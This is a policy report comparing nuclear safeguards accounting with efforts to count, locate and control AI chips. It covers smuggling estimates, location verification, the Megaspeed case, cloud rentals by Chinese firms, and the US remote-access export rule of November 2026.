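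The more plutonium a plant processes, the larger the error in its accounts. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium accounts. Japan designed a newer plant, at Rokkasho, to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, which makes the standard error about 80 kilograms. If the accountants want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss and accept a false alarm one time in twenty, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or some 260 kilograms. Because an annual balance alone could miss more than 30 bombs' worth, inspectors at such plants also use cameras, seals, more frequent balances and instruments inside the process lines.

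### Interchangeable uranium and interchangeable chips

Supplier countries attach conditions, called obligations, to the uranium they sell. Australia, for instance, allows only peaceful uses. Once a plant has mixed Australian uranium with Kazakh uranium, nobody can separate the two, so accountants treat uranium of the same grade as fungible, or interchangeable. If a plant processes 100 tonnes of Australian uranium with 300 tonnes from elsewhere, a quarter of the output carries Australia's conditions, and it doesn't matter which quarter. Companies can also swap obligations between batches in different places without shipping the uranium, as long as the batches match in quantity and quality.

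Peaceful-use obligations matter even though they exist only in the accounts. The United States makes tritium for its warheads in a commercial power reactor in Tennessee, and its policy is to fuel that reactor with uranium that carries no such obligations to foreign countries. Whether a batch qualifies depends on how the accounts record it, not on where the uranium was mined.

The IAEA's significant quantities differ by grade of uranium, so they serve as a rough conversion between grades that are not interchangeable. Analysts convert chips in a similar way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

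This conversion counts only peak operations, so it ignores how fast a chip reads its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and the links between chips also affect speed when the model is too big for one chip. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China under earlier export limits, performs only about 15 per cent as many 8-bit operations as an H100 and is counted accordingly. But it has more memory, reads it faster, and can match an H100 on some inference work. Total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, has the same weakness.

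In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year on the new index, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Much of that growth would not have counted toward a treaty limit set in H100-equivalents.

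Engineers also cannot mix chips as freely as a plant mixes uranium. Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips need different software and networking equipment, so a developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents of each does not have a working cluster of 30,000. H100-equivalents are good enough for comparing countries, but an inspector deciding whether a particular company has broken a limit would need to know which chip models the company has and how it connected them.

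### How many AI chips there are, and where

No government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides Nvidia's revenue among its chip types, then uses prices to estimate how many of each Nvidia sold. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Later figures are higher, probably because they include more months of sales. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, for example, starts from about 20 million sold between 2022 and the end of 2025.

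That total is already out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate through 2026, the stock would now be near 50 million H100-equivalents, though this is a rough extrapolation.

The estimates are also imprecise. In most of Epoch AI's ranges for sales of individual chips, the high end is about twice the low end, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China.

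Epoch AI uses customs records to divide the total between countries, which works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. It finds that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new capacity reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and puts China's share by number of chips at about 18 per cent. Measuring computing power instead of counting chips nearly halves China's share because China relies more on weaker chips.

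The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. Analysts also have to decide whether to count chips awaiting import as Chinese computing power. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports.

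### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world stock. Chinese companies held roughly another 1.16 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, so smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's computing power.

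The researchers estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with allegations in court cases and press investigations that, in total, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or went to China. The largest cases are uncertain, including that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose sites appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. The researchers therefore discount the allegations, then scale up the result by assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives about 700,000.

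The share that comes to light matters most, and it is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker support than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The researchers narrowed the range by averaging the two results, which is justified only if the methods don't share errors.

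Other estimates provide little independent confirmation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and they called the data on sellers' stocks "patchy and likely unreliable". Epoch AI modelled its market estimate on the CNAS one, and the ChinaTalk newsletter's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also builds on it.

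Trade statistics provide a separate check. When nuclear material moves between plants, nuclear accountants compare the sender's records with the receiver's. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made the same comparison for computer servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because it could have innocent causes, such as differences in how customs offices classify goods.

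The table sets these estimates beside two familiar nuclear totals.

| Goods | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | about 440 | Public lists name each one |
| Nuclear warheads | about 12,000 | Researchers combine official statements with other evidence |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about 20 million H100-equivalents | Analysts work from company accounts and prices |
| AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI extrapolates from known cases and sellers |

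Reactors are easy to count because they are few, huge and fixed in place. Military stocks of fissile material are a fairer comparison with chips, and outsiders know much less about them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, has put the uncertainty in its estimate of Russia's highly enriched uranium at about 120 tonnes, more than 4,000 significant quantities.

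By coincidence, the missing share at Tokai was also about 3 per cent, but most of that gap came from measurement and waste, and the plutonium had probably never left the plant except as waste. By contrast, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that people are diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries. A hidden project of the kind described earlier, with about 50,000 H100s at twelve sites, would equal less than a twentieth of the width of Epoch AI's range.

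### Whether a register of chips could work

All of these figures are guesses by outsiders, and an authority with access to company records could do far better. Unlike nuclear material, chips do not evaporate, stick to pipes or decay into other elements. Manufacturers can give each chip a serial number and, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, an authority could register them as they leave the factory. The equivalent of material unaccounted for would then be a whole number of chips with known serial numbers, a level of detail that no reprocessing plant can provide for its nuclear material.

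Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated, despite the large number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Inspectors could check most of the stock by dealing with five companies.

The remaining 29 per cent, nearly six million H100-equivalents, is the difficult part. These chips could complete 200 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days. They belong to many smaller companies, universities and governments, and they are easy to resell. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, reports that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale could introduce an error into the register. The United States does not yet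 have such a register for exports. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US export-control agency had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

An American register would also leave out chips that China makes for itself, though these are still few. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

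Chips seem easier to count than plutonium in solution and harder than fuel assemblies. The errors at Tokai came from chemistry, and even an honest operator would have made them. Most of the uncertainty about chips would disappear if manufacturers and owners had to report what they make, hold and sell. The rest would come from people who lie, and catching them would require a way to find chips that are not at their registered locations.

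### Finding chips without radiation

Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which can detect particles of enriched uranium too small to see, even after an operator has removed the rest. In 2023 the IAEA found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow in Iran, where the government had declared enrichment only to 60 per cent. A server rack leaves no comparable trace after someone has taken it away. Nuclear detection has limits too, because border detectors can miss highly enriched uranium, which emits much less radiation than plutonium.

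Chips give off heat when they run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. Fifty thousand H100s at one site would therefore need about 70 megawatts, which would show up in electricity records and in satellite images of the cooling equipment. An owner could avoid this by splitting the chips between sites. Chips in storage draw no power, but they also do no computing, whereas plutonium in a vault is ready for use. It is therefore acceptable for an inspector to overlook stored chips for a while, as long as somebody notices when their owner switches them on.

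### Location checks

Unlike uranium, a chip can reply to a signal, so its location can be checked remotely. In the method with the most support, a server at a known place signals the chip and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The check can therefore show that a chip sold to a buyer in Frankfurt is not in Shanghai, though it can't identify the building. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

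The CSET researchers compared five groups of methods, including video inspections and inventory software, and judged that only these timed signals and physical inspections were good enough. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. Inspectors would still have to follow up the leads.

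*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The CSET researchers call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The estimates may differ because they cover different things. Measuring where a chip is achieves little unless somebody also knows where it should be, and the CSET researchers want a single body to keep that record for every chip, even as chips change hands. They also warn that the method has serious shortcomings that have had too little attention. One difficulty is how to treat a chip that doesn't answer, since it may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or still in its box. A register based on such checks would therefore also leave some chips unaccounted for.

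The Chip Security Act, which Congress has been considering since May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to check whether they had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By July, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, senators were expected to add the act to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In mid-November negotiators had still not settled the matter, and the final text was due in December.

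The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Transformer reports that Nvidia has said its processors can already gather the necessary data, which makes Foster's account believable.

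Some opponents also fear that a location check would become a way to disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, quotes a clause that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. In this respect the bill resembles IAEA safeguards, which can reveal a diversion but cannot physically stop one.

The Chip Security Act is looser than nuclear safeguards in other ways. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among audits, timed signals and other methods. If it chooses audits, they need only be "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect them. The IAEA combines scheduled visits with short-notice inspections for this reason.

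The bill also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the passage Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner would apparently fall outside it. A country that accepts full IAEA safeguards must first declare all the nuclear material it holds. The passages Rehman quotes from the bill include no such initial declaration, and without one, whoever keeps the accounts would have no figure for the opening stock.

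## Remote access: using chips without possessing them

A chip's owner, holder and user can be three different parties, and a register would normally record only the first two. The owner can sell the chip. The holder has it in the building and could unplug it or ship it away. The user decides what it computes. A company that runs its own servers is all three, but a cloud company rents the use of its chips to others. A developer in China can train a model on chips that are in Malaysia and belong to a firm in Singapore, and keep the model.

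In the nuclear trade, too, owners do not always possess their material, since power companies often own uranium held in foreign enrichment plants. But nobody can fuel a reactor or build a bomb with uranium that stays abroad, so safeguards can concentrate on where the material is. Export controls on chips started from a similar assumption, that using chips requires possessing them. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent time on chips nearby, because they stayed with their owner. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect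 access to American AI* (2026) reports that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not cover access through the cloud. A US rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close that gap.

### One rental, from contract to weights

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to do a training run of 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed it needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which costs roughly $21 million at $3 per chip-hour. The rental might go like this:

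1. A cloud company in Singapore buys the chips and installs them in a Malaysian data centre. The chips cross borders on the way from the factory, and customs officers can check them. Nothing later in the rental has to pass through customs.
2. The Shanghai company, or a subsidiary it has set up in Singapore, signs a contract and pays. Only money and a signature cross the border.
3. The provider sends the customer's engineers their login details. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips feature in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, advertises Nvidia's GB200 and H100 systems on its website along with storage, networking and software that assigns jobs to machines. A customer of such a service needs no staff in Malaysia.
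4. The engineers send the training data. Sixty terabytes, about the size of the text behind a large language model, takes 13 hours on a line that carries ten billion bits per second.
5. The chips train the model for 100 days. Commands go out from Shanghai and progress reports come back, and both are tiny.
6. The engineers download the weights. A model as large as DeepSeek's V3, stored at 8 bits per weight, is a file of about 670 gigabytes, which takes nine minutes on the same line.
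7. The provider wipes the storage and rents the chips to someone else.

Some customers carry their training data abroad by hand instead of sending it over the network. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, close to the number in the example above.

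### Enrichment services and electricity exports

Enrichment companies also sell the use of machines that the customer does not own. A power company sends natural uranium to the plant and pays for separative work, which measures the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The amount depends on the grades of the uranium that goes in (the feed), the enriched product and the depleted leftovers (the tails). If x is the share of uranium-235:

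V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

separative work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

To get one tonne of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, with tails of 0.25 per cent, the customer supplies about 9.2 tonnes of natural uranium and buys about 6,900 separative work units.

Chip rental works the same way, so in this respect too a chip is more like a centrifuge than yellowcake. The customer supplies data, pays for chip-hours and receives model weights.

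Enriched uranium has to be shipped to the customer in heavy steel cylinders. If the exporting government refuses a licence, the customer cannot use the enrichment work it has paid for. Iran, for example, acquired an indirect share of about 10 per cent in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, in the 1970s. Iran and France fell out over the arrangement after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any of the enriched uranium.

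Staff at an enrichment plant also know what they are making, because they arrange the centrifuges for a particular grade and measure the result. A customer therefore cannot order reactor fuel and secretly receive bomb material. A cloud company, by contrast, can complete a customer's order without learning what kind of model it helped to produce.

Electricity exports resemble chip rental in another respect, because the power arrives by cable, the buyer handles no uranium, and the seller could cut off the supply. Italy, for example, closed its last reactors in 1990 and imports power from France, where reactors generate most of the electricity. Nobody worries about this as a route to nuclear weapons, because imported electricity brings a country no closer to having plutonium. Chip rental is also delivered by cable, but it leaves the customer with a lasting product, as enrichment does, and no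 ordinary nuclear trade combines these two features.

### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

ABC News reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026) mentions a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad.

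Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reportedly paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in the region. The figure comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, as reported in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). At $3 per chip-hour, $4.2 billion would buy 1.4 billion hours on H100s, enough for 20 training runs of 10^26 operations. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so it would take about 21 months to earn as much as Apex prepaid.

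These conversions give only the order of magnitude. Reuters did not report how many years the prepayment covers or what discount it bought, and Alibaba presumably wanted much of the capacity to run finished models for its customers. Alibaba has denied that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, but that leaves open whether Apex rented access to such chips.

Megaspeed's accounts, as reported in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. If all the revenue came from renting out H100s at $3 an hour each, the company had an average of about 11,000 in use that year. Yet the accounts record less than $1 million of cash spent on investment in 2024, so customers, suppliers or lenders probably financed most of the equipment.

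### The Megaspeed case

News coverage often mixes up two suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that it passed chips on to China, which would be ordinary smuggling. The other is that Chinese companies used its chips over the network, which American rules broadly allowed until November 2026. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Since only smuggling would put chips in the wrong country, a census could settle the first suspicion, but it would not show who had used the chips.

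The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into possible breaches of export controls, and Singapore opened its own in February 2025 into whether companies had made false declarations when buying servers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The US Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

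The case became famous in autumn 2026 because of Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that he resigned from Nvidia over it and that the company reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from President Trump. Press reports also said Alice Huang was suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage.

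On the day of the reinstatement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. The department will normally refuse that licence. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not assert that any diversion had occurred.

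When Reuters summed up the case on 25 November, no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said investigators had released her because they had no basis for prosecution, but were still investigating the company and six people linked to it. The American criminal investigation also remained open. Although the case is so far poor evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips, it is good evidence that Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia on a large scale.

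### Why a supplier might prefer to rent

A serious argument for allowing rentals is that a provider can switch off a rented chip but loses that control once a chip is sold. People who treat the cloud simply as a loophole give this argument too little attention.

A cloud company can suspend an account within minutes and rent the same chips to someone else the next day, so it may lose little more than one customer by enforcing its terms. It can also cap how many chips a customer uses at once, keep records, and demand new terms at each renewal. The customer accumulates no hardware, so it stays dependent on the supplier however long it rents.

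Sellers of reactors have less leverage. Operators typically refuel every year or two, so a reactor can run for months after deliveries stop, and another country may supply the fuel instead. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States eventually stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, which American companies had built. France took over the supply and the station kept running. A seller of chips has even less leverage because chips need no fuel. The seller can withhold repairs and software updates, but the buyer can keep using the chips for years without them.

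The argument works best when the data centre is in the country that wants control. If Chinese developers rented chips in the United States, where most of the chips are, American officials could demand customer records from companies under their jurisdiction and order them to close an account. A government worried about control should therefore prefer a Chinese firm that rents 10,000 chips in Virginia to one that buys 10,000.

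### Who has the switch

In Southeast Asia, neither Nvidia nor the US government controls whether the chips stay on. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Entity List now keeps the company from getting new American equipment, but neither step turned off the chips already in Malaysian data centres. BIS's May 2026 guidance also did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had. Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling and Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List, long enough for five consecutive 100-day training runs.

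A host government could order a cut-off where the United States cannot, but it may not want to. According to AsiaOne, Singapore does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" and acts only when someone breaks its own laws. It has also complained that the United States gave it only "limited" help with its inquiries into chip deals.

A provider's financial interests can also discourage it from cutting off a customer. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had pledged its entire business to Apex as security for the Alibaba deal. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. Cutting off the customer would be very expensive for a provider in that position. If the provider failed to deliver, the customer might even have a claim on the chips, which nobody could have exported to it directly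 without a licence. Such prepayments are common in the data-centre business, according to the person who described this one to Reuters, so the problem may not be unusual.

### What the provider knows

Providers bill customers for chips and time, so they know how many chips each customer has and for how long. Multiplying chips by hours and by speed gives an upper limit on the operations the customer can have performed, so a provider that does this calculation cannot miss a run of 10^26 operations carried out entirely on its chips. Electricity use and network traffic also hint at whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them, while a popular chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' day. A customer could disguise these patterns, but this would slow its work somewhat.

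Finding out what the model is for is much harder. A customer who rents whole machines runs its own software on them and can encrypt its stored data. Nvidia's H100 and later chips also have a mode designed to shield the data they are processing from the company that runs the machines. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this protection, and a provider that insisted on reading its customers' work would lose many of them. The provider can therefore measure precisely how much work the machines do but has to guess what that work produces, which is almost the reverse of the situation at an enrichment plant.

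Even the amount of compute a customer uses is uncertain when the customer rents from several providers. If a developer rents 4,000 H100s from each of twelve companies and trains with DiLoCo, each company sees an ordinary medium-sized customer. Only someone able to compare all twelve sets of bills would notice a run of 10^26 operations.

The name on the bill may not reveal who is using the chips. A data-centre owner may lease a hall to a cloud company, which sells capacity to a reseller, which serves a subsidiary of the real user, and each of them may know only its immediate customer. The name Apex Enterprise Solutions, for example, gives no hint of Alibaba. Megaspeed itself is also opaque. Alice Huang transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, a weeks-old company, in late 2023, but she was still Megaspeed's chief executive when officials interviewed her in June 2025. The same two people are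 the only listed officers of both companies, and Reuters could not immediately contact Swiftdata.

Regulators have begun to ask for the kind of customer checks that banks perform. A US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users as a condition of export. The November rule goes further by requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries. Such checks should catch careless customers, but banks have done them for decades and money launderers still get through by using shell companies and borrowed names.

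### What remains after a cut-off

A provider that discovers a forbidden customer can stop the work but cannot take back what the customer has already downloaded, whereas an enrichment plant that stopped work partway through would still have all the uranium. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training in case the hardware fails. A customer that downloads each checkpoint and loses its account on day 60 of a 100-day run can continue from the latest copy on someone else's chips. It would lose a few hours of training, plus the time it takes to find new chips and adapt the software to them.

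Early detection therefore matters far more than fast suspension. If a provider takes four months to realise who the customer is, a 100-day run will already be over, even if the provider can suspend the account in minutes.

The provider's ability to cut off access still matters for inference. Someone who takes the weights home can run only as many copies as the chips there allow, and Patel was worried about the number of copies. A Chinese company that trained its model in Malaysia and also relies on Malaysian chips to serve its users would lose much of its capacity if the provider cut it off. It could look for another provider, but at the largest scale it would have few to choose from, since a handful of American companies own most of the chips.

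## How US export law came to cover rented computing power

The US rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, requires a licence for large rentals of AI chips to companies from China and certain other countries. It does this indirectly, by making the supply and use of the chips depend on who the data centre's customers are.

### Why a law about shipments missed rentals

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods, software and technology (meaning technical know-how). Companies need a licence to send certain items out of the United States, move them between foreign countries, or transfer them within one. The regulations also cover many chips made abroad, under a provision for products made with American technology or equipment. A processor that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia can therefore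 need an American licence.

Computing power is not a good, software or know-how. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly took the view that a company could let foreigners use software on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

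The chip controls of October 2022 did not change this opinion. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain items for making chips, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS extended them to Macau in January 2023, according to National Law Review, which closed an obvious route into China.

A more important change came on 17 November 2023, when BIS began to consider where a buyer's parent company was based as well as where the chips were going. According to Wise, Leonard and Young (2026) in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, the Biden administration moved this headquarters test into a larger set of regulations, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, which left exporters unsure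 whether the older test still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. Because the test covered purchases but not rentals, it probably made renting more attractive.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The first proposals were meant to identify who was renting computing power. In January 2021, in the last days of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who trained large models. BIS proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

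That proposal would have done little about the rentals in Southeast Asia. It applied to American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resold their services, so it would not have covered a Singaporean company with its own chips in Malaysia. It also would have required the companies it covered only to identify their customers, not to turn them away.

The AI Diffusion Rule went further, with requirements that the government never enforced. According to Hogan Lovells, some buyers had to certify that they would not pass chips on, or sell cloud access to them, outside an approved group of countries. For the largest purchases, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

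In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if they knew it would train models for Chinese customers to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government control remote access. It would cover the use of a controlled item over a network even if no one ships or transfers the item, which is more direct than the approach BIS eventually took. The House passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, which went to the Senate. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026.

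BIS also issued its rule on chip sales to China in January 2026. The rule allowed officials to consider sales of chips up to a certain performance level, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on the total computing power shipped to China, set at half the amount shipped to American customers for the same product.

A company in China that bought H200s under licence now had to check its remote users, but a company in Malaysia that rented more powerful chips to Chinese customers generally did not have to.

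### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally dealt with rentals directly. It mostly uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", a change prescribed by the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term here means AI in general, not a system that outperforms humans at everything, and "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

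The main provision, section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The test concerns the customer, so it applies to data centres in Norway and Malaysia alike, although CyberScoop describes the data centres themselves as being in the embargoed countries.

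Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singaporean subsidiary that reportedly prepaid for capacity in Southeast Asia, would meet the headquarters test because its parent, Alibaba, is based in Hangzhou, even though Alibaba's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. A customer cannot easily avoid the rule by using a middleman, since the rule covers indirect access and computing done "for" such a company as well as by it.

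A data centre might buy its chips to serve German customers and switch to Chinese customers a year later. The chips stay where they are, but American law has long treated a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, and BIS used that idea to require a licence for the switch too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for goods with a small American component does not apply.

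In this way, a law about goods came to cover a service without BIS declaring computing power an export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 opinion but does not overturn it entirely. Rentals of chips located in the United States apparently remain outside the rule, because those chips are neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. This exclusion makes some sense, since American officials have control over providers at home.

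BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to the listed customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In that time, a customer could complete most of a 100-day training run that was just beginning when the rule took effect, or finish one that was already more than ten days old. The threat of export restrictions has more force against a provider that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips than against one that already has all it wants.

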